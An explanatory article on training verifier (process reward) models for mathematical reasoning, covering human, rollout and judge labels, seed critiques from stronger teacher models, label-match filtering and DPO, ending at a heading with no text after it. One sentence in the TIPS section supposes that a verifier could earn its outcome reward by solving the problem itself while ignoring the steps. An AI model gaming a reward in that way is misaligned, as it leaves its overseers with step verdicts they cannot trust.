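# Training a verifier model with help from stronger models: seed critiques, preference optimisation and extra compute at inference

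## What a verifier is and why its training labels are scarce

A verifier is a model that judges whether another model's answer to a problem is correct. The other model, usually a large language model, is called the policy model. Developers use verifiers to choose among several answers to the same question, or to supply the score that a policy model learns to raise during training. A verifier in either role is also called a reward model. Most of the research concerns mathematics, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one, though checking the reasoning that led to the answer is much harder.

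To train a verifier, developers need solutions whose correct and incorrect parts are already labelled. These labels are scarce because a competent reader has to check each solution line by line. A common remedy is to have a stronger model write assessments of many solutions. Developers discard the assessments that contradict the labels they have and train a smaller model on the rest.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example of an error a verifier has to catch. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. In its first two steps, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, recalls that the cosine repeats every 360° and correctly subtracts 360 from 568 to get cos 208°. In the third step, it turns 208° into −28° by using the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when cos(180° − θ) actually equals −cos θ. In the fourth,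 it uses the fact that an angle and its negative have the same cosine to reach cos 28°. The right answer is 152, since cos θ = cos(360° − θ).

A good verifier accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. The fourth is hard to grade because it applies a valid rule to a wrong number. For this reason, most datasets label a solution only up to its first error.

### Types of verifier

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the finished answer, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. An ORM would learn from the cosine example that the solution is wrong, but it would need many other examples to work out which kind of step was to blame. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) think this explains why the PRM in their OpenAI study, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, picked correct solutions more reliably than their ORM. To rank solutions with the PRM, they multiply each solution's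 step scores, so ten steps that each score 0.95 give about 0.60.

Labels for an ORM take almost no effort to produce when the final answer is known, but any solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is labelled correct. Zheng and colleagues had experts look for such cases. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 18.8% on MATH (competition problems). It rose to 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two sets of olympiad-level problems. On hard problems, then, the final answer was a poor guide to whether the steps were correct, though the solutions came from twelve open models of 2024 or earlier, and newer policy models may well do better.

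Verifiers also differ in what they output. A discriminative verifier gives a score with no written reasoning. Developers usually build one by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a probability r that the step is correct. Training minimises −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where the label y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. A generative verifier writes an analysis of the step and then a verdict such as "Yes" or "No", and the probability it assigns to "Yes" can serve as the score. The analysis and verdict together form a critique.

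*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal et al., 2025) points out that a discriminative verifier gives little insight into its scores and uses a fixed amount of computation on each judgement. A generative verifier can use more computation by writing a longer critique or several critiques. It also needs more from its training data, because it has to learn to write out why a step is wrong. Human step labels mark the wrong step without an explanation, which is the main reason for bringing in a stronger model.

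### Where step labels come from

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released. They collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. To join the main phase, each labeller had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. That is a fairly loose standard, though the researchers kept testing labellers and removed those whose work got worse.

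Human labelling was too expensive for Lightman and colleagues to repeat under different conditions, so they used their largest PRM instead of people in those comparisons. To get more from each human label, they mostly showed labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful as random selection did. Selecting solutions this way also skewed the human-labelled data, in which only 14.2% of solutions end in a correct answer. All of these solutions came from one GPT-4-based model working on one collection of problems.

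Monte Carlo rollouts replace the human reader with repeated trials. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take a solution up to a given step and have a model, the completer, finish it N times. The soft label is the fraction of the N endings that match the known answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one ending matches and 0 otherwise, so a step with two matches in eight gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. With N = 8, they labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems without human marking.

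They also checked the method against 160 steps they had labelled by hand, and 86% of the hard labels were correct. That figure somewhat overstates the dataset's accuracy, because it comes from easy GSM8K problems and a 70-billion-parameter completer with N = 4, whereas a 7-billion-parameter completer with N = 8 produced the actual training labels. Accuracy fell as N rose past 4, because more attempts give a bad step more chances to reach the right answer by luck. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies rollout labels to writing software tests, reports a similar error rate, with reviewers correcting 46 of 450 step labels (10.2%). If one label in ten were wrong, independently of the others, fewer than half of all seven-step solutions would have every label right.

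Rollouts need no experts, but they use a lot of computation. With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 completions (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *SCAN*).

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, attribute the noise in rollout labels to what rollouts measure. A rollout label estimates the chance of success from the current step onward, whereas a verifier is supposed to judge whether the step itself is correct. A wrong step can get a good label if the completer repairs the mistake, and a correct step can get a bad label if the completer makes a mistake later.

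Ding and colleagues saw both kinds of labelling error when they compared rollout labels from four completers with expert marks. Labels that placed the first error too early clustered on questions the completer could rarely solve. With a strong Qwen completer, labels that placed it too late clustered on questions the completer usually solved. A better completer should therefore produce fewer wrong labels overall, but those that remain will tend to be too lenient.

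It is less clear what to do with steps from which only one or two rollouts reach the right answer. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that such steps act like wrong steps mislabelled as correct and harm training. Yet when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of successful rollouts a step needed to count as correct, their verifiers got worse. These findings can both be true, because a stricter threshold corrects the labels of some wrong steps that led to the right answer by luck, but also marks many correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

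The remaining source of labels is a judge, a general model prompted to read a solution and point to the first error. The judge reads each solution only once, whereas rollouts take dozens of completions, but good judges tend to write at length. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling the data for one judge-labelled verifier, UniversalPRM, took over 4 billion generated tokens (word fragments). They matched the accuracy of full labelling with half the labels by sending the judge only the solutions on which the verifier in training was unsure.

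Judges tend to be lenient. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, it passed 93.1% of the correct MATH solutions in ProcessBench but located the first error in only 46.3% of the flawed ones. On Omni-MATH, it located the first error in 36.6% of flawed solutions. Khalifa and colleagues describe other failures in the judges they tried. Changing a few words of the prompt could move the test score by 3 or 4 points. Some judges ignored the solution and solved the problem from scratch, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

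Agreement with people also depends on what the judge has to assess. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a judge to label the work of models that search documents before answering. The research team marked 50 records of this work themselves and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. In a second audit, a frontier model agreed with the judge almost perfectly on answer steps (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but very little on intermediate reasoning steps (κ = 0.12). Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, and the auditor was asked whether each one added "new useful information", which is vaguer than whether a calculation is right, so the low figure may not carry over to mathematics.

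### Measuring a verifier

Comparing these sources fairly requires a test set with reliable labels. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions drawn from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each solution or declared it correct. Three experts read each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement, so the test leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest to judge. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed only 47.8% of the time.

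A verifier gets two marks on ProcessBench. The error detection rate is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first wrong step, and flagging a different step earns nothing. The acceptance rate is the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. On the MATH part, the verifier that She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, trained has a detection rate of 71.2% and an acceptance rate of 83.5%, which gives

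F1 = 2 × 71.2 × 83.5 / (71.2 + 83.5) = 76.9.

The harmonic mean is low when either score is low. One verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's labels passed 95.0% of correct Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4.0% of the errors. The ordinary average of those two scores is 49.5, while their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 7.7. The main ProcessBench figure is the average of the F1 scores on the benchmark's four parts.

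*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduced a complementary test of 6,216 cases in nine categories. GPT-4o created most of the cases by planting particular kinds of error, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition, in correct PRM800K solutions. People scored 83.8 on the test, while the best model in the original study scored 68.8.

### How the label source affects the verifier

Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise similar 7-billion-parameter discriminative verifiers on labels from each source and tested them on ProcessBench.

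| Source of step labels | Training solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best results with the fewest solutions. Their lead was largest on the hard problems, even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems. The rows for the new rollout data and the judge best show the effect of the labels, because the solutions are identical. Rollout labels did better than the judge's on easy problems, where the completer rarely fails, but much worse on olympiad problems.

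Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources by consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A verifier trained on these far outperformed the one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter probably works because the two methods seldom make the same mistake, since rollout labels go wrong through chance in the completions and the judge's through misreading the solution, but it cannot remove the errors they share.

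With more data, the approach outperformed human labels. The group generated 3 million solutions, kept 1.5 million after filtering, and trained a verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, that reached an average F1 of 73.5. Duan and colleagues estimate that labelling on this scale took over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) generated tokens. Much of the verifier's quality also came from the judge, a model ten times its size. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still ranked this verifier first overall in its ProcessBench comparison, and a verifier trained on pseudo-labels alone scored very low.

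### Three stages of training and use

Generative verifiers can get more out of each human label, and R-PRM follows the usual sequence. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a small model learns to reproduce a stronger teacher model's critiques of PRM800K steps, excluding critiques whose verdict contradicts the human label. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the small model writes several critiques of the same step, and training makes those with the right verdict more likely relative to those with the wrong one. At inference, with no further training, the verifier writes K critiques of each step and averages the probabilities of "Yes". Papers on such methods often say that they need only limited annotation, but the amounts differ enormously. Khalifa and colleagues used about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K, to select 1,000 critiques for fine-tuning. R-PRM also describes its annotations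 as limited, but it ran the teacher four times on each PRM800K case and so drew on most of the dataset, producing about 289,000 examples for fine-tuning and 269,000 for preference optimisation.

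## Getting seed critiques from a stronger model

PRM800K's labels come without reasons, so a stronger teacher model has to write the critiques that a smaller verifier first learns from. Seed critiques are the ones that developers keep for this first round of training. The usual procedure has five parts:

1. Choose problems with written solutions whose steps already have labels.
2. Give the teacher a problem, a solution up to a certain step, and instructions for writing a critique, but not the label.
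3. Sample several critiques of the same step, because a teacher can judge a step wrongly on one attempt and correctly on the next.
4. Apply the label-match filter, which keeps a critique only if its verdict agrees with the known label.
5. Fine-tune the smaller model to reproduce the critiques that remain.

The last part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Let Q be the problem, s₁ to sᵢ the solution up to the step in question, and y₁ to yₜ the tokens of the critique, with the verdict at the end. Training minimises

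L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | Q, s₁, …, sᵢ, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where j runs from 1 to t. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the teacher's text a higher probability, given everything before it. The verdict comes after the analysis, so the model learns to predict it from the analysis as well as from the step.

All tokens count equally in this sum, so in a 500-token critique the verdict contributes about one term and the rest come from the wording of the analysis. Fine-tuning at this stage therefore mostly teaches the model to write like the teacher. The model learns to give correct verdicts because the filter has removed critiques that end in wrong ones.

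### The prompt and data behind R-PRM

She et al. used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, as the teacher for R-PRM. Their prompt makes the teacher write under five fixed headings. The teacher first explains each previous step and looks for errors there. It then describes the current step and the part of the problem that the step addresses. Under the data-source heading, it traces every number or fact in the step back to the problem or an earlier step. Under the consistency heading, it checks whether the step contradicts itself or earlier steps. Under the calculation heading, it checks any arithmetic, for instance by reversing the operation. After a short conclusion, the critique ends with a fixed question about whether the step is correct and the answer "Yes" or "No", so that a program can read the verdict and compare it with the label.

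The cosine problem in the previous section, where a false identity turned 208° into −28°, shows why the headings might help. A teacher following this prompt has to look for the source of that identity, and neither the problem nor the earlier steps contain one. It also has to check whether the two values match, and they don't, since cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) is about 0.88.

Reviewing previous steps matters when each step looks fine by itself. In one example from She and colleagues, the problem is to find the smallest two-digit prime that is not prime when its digits are reversed. The solution correctly identifies 19 as prime but doesn't reverse it, then moves on to 23 and gives that as the answer. Everything it states about 23 is true, but 19 reversed is 91, or 7 × 13, so the answer is 19. A discriminative verifier trained on PRM800K gave the step about 23 a score of 0.86. The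 finished R-PRM reviewed the earlier steps and gave it 0.055.

She and her colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, for one pass over the roughly 289,000 critiques left after filtering. They held back 20,000 examples and kept the model version with the lowest loss on them.

After this stage, R-PRM had an average F1 of 65.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a discriminative verifier built from the same base model and trained directly on PRM800K's labels. The training data doesn't account for all of the 8.7-point difference, because R-PRM averaged ten critiques of each step while the discriminative verifier gave one score.

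Training on more critiques improved the verifier considerably. With 12,800 critiques, the average F1 was 52.6 according to the first version of the paper, still below the discriminative verifier. It rose to about 60.1 with 64,000 critiques and 65.2 with the full set. Each doubling of the data added roughly three points at first and a little over two later, so the gains had slowed but not stopped by the full set.

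The trained model also had a higher average F1 than its teacher, which scored 57.4 with ten critiques and a majority vote. The smaller model led by 10 to 13 points on the three harder parts of the test, but the teacher led on GSM8K, by 82.3 to 77.2. On the MATH part, the teacher found the first error in 42.8% of flawed solutions and passed 95.3% of correct ones. The smaller model found the first error in 60.3% and passed 88.2%, so it was much stricter than its teacher.

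She and colleagues take this as evidence that their method does more than copy the teacher. A plausible explanation is that the label-match filter discarded critiques that disagreed with the human labels, so the smaller model was trained only on teacher judgements that matched human ones. Using a mathematics model as the student may also have helped, though mathematical training alone does not make a model a good judge. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model of the same family, had an average F1 of only 46.1 when prompted to judge without further training.

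### A thousand critiques from a reasoning model

Khalifa and colleagues used far less data for their verifier, ThinkPRM. They started from reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought and to check their own work before answering. They tested whether prompting alone makes such a model a good verifier by having four open models judge solutions from the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH parts of ProcessBench.

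The results were poor for three of the four. Many outputs contained no usable verdict, because of the looping and other failures described in the previous section. Slightly rewording the prompt could move the score by a few points, but changing the form of the verdict had a much larger effect. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, had an F1 of 50.6 when it had to give one verdict on the whole solution. The score rose to 65.4 when the model had to name the first wrong step before giving its verdict, and fell to 40.1 when it had to give a verdict on every step. A developer who relies on prompting would have to search for a good prompt for each new model. The best prompt for QwQ also more than doubled its share of invalid outputs, to 18.3%.

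Output length helped flag inaccurate critiques. One of the models was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's reasoning. Its accurate critiques usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens. The inaccurate ones varied more in length and clustered between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, where the model was looping or repeating the same doubts.

Khalifa and colleagues then used QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher. Their prompt had it critique a PRM800K solution one step at a time, put "correct" or "incorrect" in a box after each step, and stop at the first wrong one. They sampled four critiques per solution and went on until 1,000 had passed three filters:

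- The critique had a readable verdict on every step it was supposed to judge.
- All of those verdicts matched the human labels.
- The critique was at most 4,096 tokens long.

They also kept the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions roughly equal, at 486 and 514. The final set covered 869 problems, with about 8,000 step labels and critiques averaging 1,037 tokens. Training the 14-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and training the 32-billion-parameter one took four and a half hours.

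The table gives the results on OlympiadBench before and after fine-tuning. The R1-Qwen models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning.

| Model | F1 before | Invalid outputs before | F1 after | Invalid outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

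These scores can't be compared with R-PRM's because the models only had to decide whether a solution was correct, not locate the error. Random guessing gets 39.1 on this version of the test.

Some of the improvement came from learning the output format. The smallest model originally produced no usable verdict more than half the time, and a thousand examples were enough to fix that. But QwQ gained 22.5 points even though its share of invalid outputs rose, so training on the critiques must also have improved its judgement. QwQ had written those critiques itself, and the 14-billion-parameter model, which gained 14.5 points, was a better judge than QwQ, its teacher, even before training. In this experiment, a teacher did not have to be stronger than the student to be useful. Much of the benefit probably came from the filters, which selected the teacher's better attempts.

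A thousand critiques would do little for a model that cannot already check mathematics. R-PRM with 12,800 critiques still trailed the discriminative verifier, whereas ThinkPRM outperformed a discriminative verifier built on the same base model and trained on about 712,000 step labels. The main difference is probably that the R1 and QwQ models had already learned to reason at length, so fine-tuning only had to teach them to apply that ability to someone else's solution. When Khalifa and colleagues collected 65,000 critiques in the same way, the resulting verifiers chose better answers to MATH problems but did somewhat worse outside mathematics.

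### Filtering on every step or only on the final answer

The label-match filter requires labels, and labels for final answers are much cheaper than labels for steps. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether final-answer labels would suffice. For one version of their data, they kept only critiques whose verdicts on every step agreed with the human labels. For the other, they ignored the step labels and kept a critique if it accepted the last step of a solution with a correct final answer, or rejected the last step of a solution with a wrong one.

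The filter on final answers let through almost twice as many critiques, 128,000 compared with 65,000. But the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the larger set was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions to MATH problems than the one trained on the smaller set. This comparison used only one small model and did not measure how well the verifiers find errors.

The looser filter can keep critiques that misjudge individual steps. Suppose a solution has its first error in step five of eight, and a critique accepts that step but objects to something harmless in step eight. The filter keeps the critique because it agrees with the label on the final answer, and the verifier learns both to overlook a real error and to reject a sound step. Solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning cause the opposite problem, because the filter selects critiques that approve the last step.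 Such solutions are common on hard problems, as the previous section showed.

Labels for final answers may be more useful as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TIPS, a method that needs no filter on step labels. The verifier writes an analysis, gives a verdict on each step, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Only that last prediction is rewarded. The idea is that a model which follows the steps faithfully will predict the outcome better, so its step verdicts should improve without being rewarded directly. This depends on the outcome being hard to predict in other ways. If the model can solve the problem itself and compare answers, it can earn the reward while paying little attention to the steps.

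### Giving the teacher more to work with

A filter can only select from the critiques the teacher writes. Another approach is to make the teacher's task easier, so that more of its critiques are good before any filtering.

In an early example, *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave the teacher a reference solution to use when writing critiques. Their verifiers judged whole answers to GSM8K problems as correct or incorrect, and they worried about filtering critiques on that verdict alone. A teacher that guesses between two verdicts will match the label half the time, and its critique will then pass the filter however weak the reasoning.

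If the teacher is also given a correct solution, it can look for the point where the solution it is judging diverges from the correct one. A model can write this reference solution, as long as it reaches the known answer, although its reasoning might still be bad. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues still applied the label-match filter to the resulting critiques, then removed the reference from the training examples because the verifier would not have one when in use. Verifiers trained on these critiques did considerably better than those trained on critiques written without a reference.

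In one of their examples, a man replaces cable with streaming services. Two of the services normally cost $10 each, and he gets 20% off for buying them together. The solution wrongly uses $10 as the full price of the pair and gets $8. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the pair should cost $20 less 20%, or $16, and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015. It had learned to write down an expected result and compare the solution with it, even though it no longer had a reference to copy the result from.

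The teacher here was Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model that had also written the solutions, and the students were smaller models from Google's Gemma family. As with R-PRM, the trained students judged solutions better than the prompted teacher did. Training on several critiques of the same solution also worked better than training on one. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues suspect that any single critique may contain errors, and that training on several keeps the student from learning them.

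They also mixed correct solutions into the training data so that the model learned to solve problems as well as judge them. The total loss was the fine-tuning loss on critiques plus the loss on solutions, weighted by λ. A moderate share of solutions improved the verifier on every task they tried, but too large a share made it worse.

A reference solution helps the teacher with the reasoning as a whole, and the teacher can check calculations by running a program. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, a later version of ThinkPRM's teacher, write an analysis of each step followed by code to test it. They ran the code and added its output to the critique before the teacher went on. When the output contradicted the analysis, the teacher usually continued its analysis until the two agreed.

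GenPRM's labels came from rollouts instead of people. The usual rule, that one successful completion is enough, lets through steps that make success less likely without ruling it out. Zhao and colleagues replaced this rule with one they call relative progress estimation. If m is the share of completions that succeed before the step and m′ the share that succeed after it, they compute

P = m′ / m

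and label the step correct if P is at least 0.8. Suppose 60% of completions succeed before a step and 30% after it. P is 0.5, so the step counts as wrong, whereas the older rule would accept it because 30% is more than zero. A fall from 60% to 54% gives 0.9, and the step passes. Estimating these shares takes a lot of computation. The group ran between 32 and 128 completions per step, with the most on problems that the model rarely solved.

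The new rule raised the average F1 from 73.2 to 75.2. Requiring P to be at least 1 lowered it to 72.3, perhaps because the estimates are noisy and a sound step that leaves the chances unchanged often appears to lower them a little. Most of the improvement from the 0.8 threshold was on GSM8K, where F1 rose from 72.9 to 78.7. F1 rose by less than two points on MATH and on Omni-MATH, and fell by one on OlympiadBench. The rule therefore seems to do little to improve step labels on hard questions, where rollout labels are weakest.

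Finally, Zhao and colleagues applied consensus filtering, keeping only solutions where the teacher and the rollout labels agreed on every step. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples, all based on problems from the MATH training set.

Their experiments also give the clearest evidence that the text of a critique is useful. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the full critiques and another on the same examples with only the "Yes" or "No". With one critique per step, the first had an average F1 of 75.2, and the second had 60.0. The labels were the same, so the 15-point difference came from learning and using written analysis. Code contributed much less. With eight critiques per step, F1 was 80.5 for the model trained on analysis and code, 78.8 for analysis alone, and 69.6 for code alone. Many errors in mathematical solutions are errors of logic, which a short program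 can check only if someone first works out what to test.

*ScalePRM* (2025) uses no known labels. In one version, the teacher writes 16 critiques of each solution, and the method keeps one that matches the majority. It started with 64,000 solutions and kept about 63,000 critiques, so few solutions were lost. But the majority can still be wrong, because a teacher that regularly overlooks a certain kind of error will overlook it in most of the 16 critiques.

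### How the filter changes the data

The label-match filter removes critiques in which the teacher misjudged the case. Teachers tend to be lenient, like the judges in the previous section, so the filter discards more critiques of flawed cases than of correct ones and leaves too few flawed cases in the training set.

For example, if a teacher critiques 500 flawed and 500 correct cases once each, catching 43% of the errors and passing 95% of the correct cases, the filter keeps 215 critiques of flawed cases and 475 of correct ones. The share of flawed cases falls from 50% before filtering to 31% (215 of 690) afterwards.

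The percentages are close to those of R-PRM's teacher on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the example does not reconstruct R-PRM's training data. Those figures describe verdicts on whole solutions after a vote among ten critiques, and PRM800K's cases are not evenly divided. In general, if a share e of the cases is flawed, and the teacher catches a share d of the errors and passes a share a of the correct cases, the share of flawed cases after filtering is

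ed / (ed + (1 − e)a).

Correct steps usually far outnumber flawed ones from the start, because a solution can have many correct steps before its first error. If 10% of steps were flawed, the same teacher would leave fewer than 5% flawed. In ThinkPRM's data, about half of the solutions were incorrect, but only 7.7% of steps were labelled incorrect.

The table shows how the result changes with the teacher and the sampling. Every row starts from 500 flawed and 500 correct cases. The third row uses the teacher's rates on Omni-MATH, and the last uses the rates on MATH that She and colleagues list for o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI.

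| Method | Flawed cases kept | Correct cases kept | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critique per case | 215 | 475 | 31% |
| Up to four attempts per case, keeping one | 447 | 500 | 47% |
| One critique per case, harder problems | 137 | 444 | 24% |
| One critique per case, stronger teacher | 418 | 476 | 47% |

The simplest remedy is to rebalance the data, either by dropping critiques of correct cases until they no longer outnumber critiques of flawed ones, or by giving critiques of flawed cases more weight in the loss. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The same problem arises when a critic is trained with reinforcement learning. If the policy model answers 80% of questions correctly, a critic that approves every answer is right 80% of the time. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) therefore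 selects equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and shows that a larger reward for right verdicts on the rarer kind has a similar effect.

Rebalancing corrects the proportions but cannot restore the flawed cases that the teacher missed. In the example, 285 of the 500 flawed cases are lost, and they are probably the ones with the subtlest errors. After rebalancing, the verifier would train on plenty of flawed steps, but mostly ones with errors that were easy for the teacher to detect.

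Sampling more critiques can recover some of these cases. If each attempt has an independent 43% chance of catching the error, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.57⁴, or about 89%. The developer must then keep only one critique per case, because keeping every critique that passes would quadruple the data but leave the share of flawed cases at 31%. It makes sense to use the extra attempts on flawed cases where the first critique failed, since nearly all the correct cases pass on the first attempt.

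The estimate of 89% is too optimistic, however, because attempts are not independent. A teacher that misses an error once is likely to miss it again for the same reason, especially at a low sampling temperature, where attempts are more alike. Repeated attempts also give the teacher more chances to reject a flawed step for a reason unrelated to the actual flaw, and the filter cannot separate such critiques from good ones. Showing the teacher a reference solution, or telling it which step people marked wrong, should help more on the hardest cases, but it makes the verdict a weaker check on the reasoning.

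A stronger teacher improves both the proportions and the range of errors. With o1-mini's rates, the filter would keep 418 of the 500 flawed cases, almost twice as many as with the weaker teacher, including many that the weaker one never caught. Each critique costs more, which matters when a developer needs hundreds of thousands of them but much less when a thousand are enough.

It is unclear how much a skewed mix harmed R-PRM. After fine-tuning, it was still better at passing correct MATH solutions (88.2%) than at finding errors (60.3%), as expected if its training data contained too few errors. But the discriminative verifier trained directly on PRM800K, with no teacher or filter, was even more lenient, scoring 90.1% and 48.0% on the same measures. Some of the leniency must therefore have another source, such as the human-labelled data or the difficulty of finding errors.

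## Preference optimisation on right and wrong critiques

Preference optimisation uses the critiques that the label-match filter discards, since they show how a judgement can go wrong. Developers pair a critique whose verdict matches the label with a critique of the same step whose verdict contradicts it, and train the verifier to favour the first.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, were among the first to apply preference optimisation to a judge's written reasoning. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, compare two answers to the same request, explain its reasoning and pick the better answer. Fine-tuning the model on its own explanations that led to the right choice left its accuracy on new comparisons unchanged at about 67%, probably because imitating text it had written itself taught it little. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they trained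 the model to prefer those explanations over ones that had led to the wrong choice.

### Which steps give a pair

In the cosine problem from the opening section, the third step relies on a false identity, so its label is "wrong". Suppose a model writes four critiques of that step. It accepts the step in three of them, but in the fourth it calculates both cosines, finds that they differ and rejects the step. A developer can pair the fourth critique with any of the other three. If the model had reached the same verdict in all four, the developer could not form a pair from this step.

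This requirement changes the mix of training data. If each of four critiques has an independent chance p of a right verdict, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

The teacher in the previous section's example catches 43% of errors and passes 95% of correct cases. It has an 86% chance of producing a pair on a flawed case and a 19% chance on a correct one. With 500 flawed and 500 correct cases, 430 flawed and 93 correct ones would give a pair, so 82% of the cases in the preference data would be flawed, compared with 31% after the label-match filter. If 10% of the original cases were flawed, flawed cases would make up about 34% of the preference data, compared with less than 5% after the filter.

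Real critiques of the same step tend to agree, so there would be fewer pairs than this, but pairing should still make up for some of the flawed cases that the filter loses. Pairing may also make the verifier stricter. In every pair on a flawed step, the favoured critique ends in "No" and the rejected one in "Yes", so the verifier can reduce its loss on these pairs by outputting "No" more often.

### The DPO loss

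Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns each pair into a loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(Y⁺ | x) / π₀(Y⁺ | x)) − log(π(Y⁻ | x) / π₀(Y⁻ | x)) ] )

- x is the problem together with the solution up to the step in question.
- Y⁺ is the critique with the right verdict, and Y⁻ the one with the wrong verdict.
- π(Y | x) is the probability that the verifier in training assigns to the whole critique Y, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
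- π₀ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the verifier from before this stage.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive constant that determines how much a given change in the probabilities affects the loss.

Each log-ratio measures how far training has moved the probability of one critique. Suppose it is +2 for the right critique, which makes that critique about 7.4 times as likely as before, and −3 for the wrong one, which is now about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin between them is

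0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5.

Since σ(0.5) is about 0.6225, the loss is −log 0.6225 = 0.474. At the start of training, the verifier and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693.

Even these large changes in probability reduce the loss by only about a third, so training continues to push the two critiques apart. The strength of the push is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the learning signal. It starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.38 in this example. With β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5, a loss of 0.079 and a learning signal of 0.08, so this pair would have little further effect on training. A larger β therefore keeps the verifier closer to the reference model. Qin and colleagues used β = 0.1 for a model that judges computer programs, and *Judging the Justification* (2026)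 gives the same value for a judge trained by fine-tuning and then DPO.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, even though the right critique would be less likely than before training. DPO therefore makes right critiques more likely relative to wrong ones, but not necessarily more likely overall. Supervised fine-tuning has a different weakness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* that it can make both good and bad outputs more likely, because nothing in its loss makes the bad ones less likely.

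DPO also treats each critique as a whole. If a critique is sound for 400 tokens and then contains an arithmetic mistake, the loss lowers the probability of all of it. A single pair therefore gives little information about which sentence was wrong, and the verifier has to learn that from many pairs. Because the preference depends only on the verdict, a critique with bad reasoning can also be preferred if its verdict is correct.

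### R-PRM's first round
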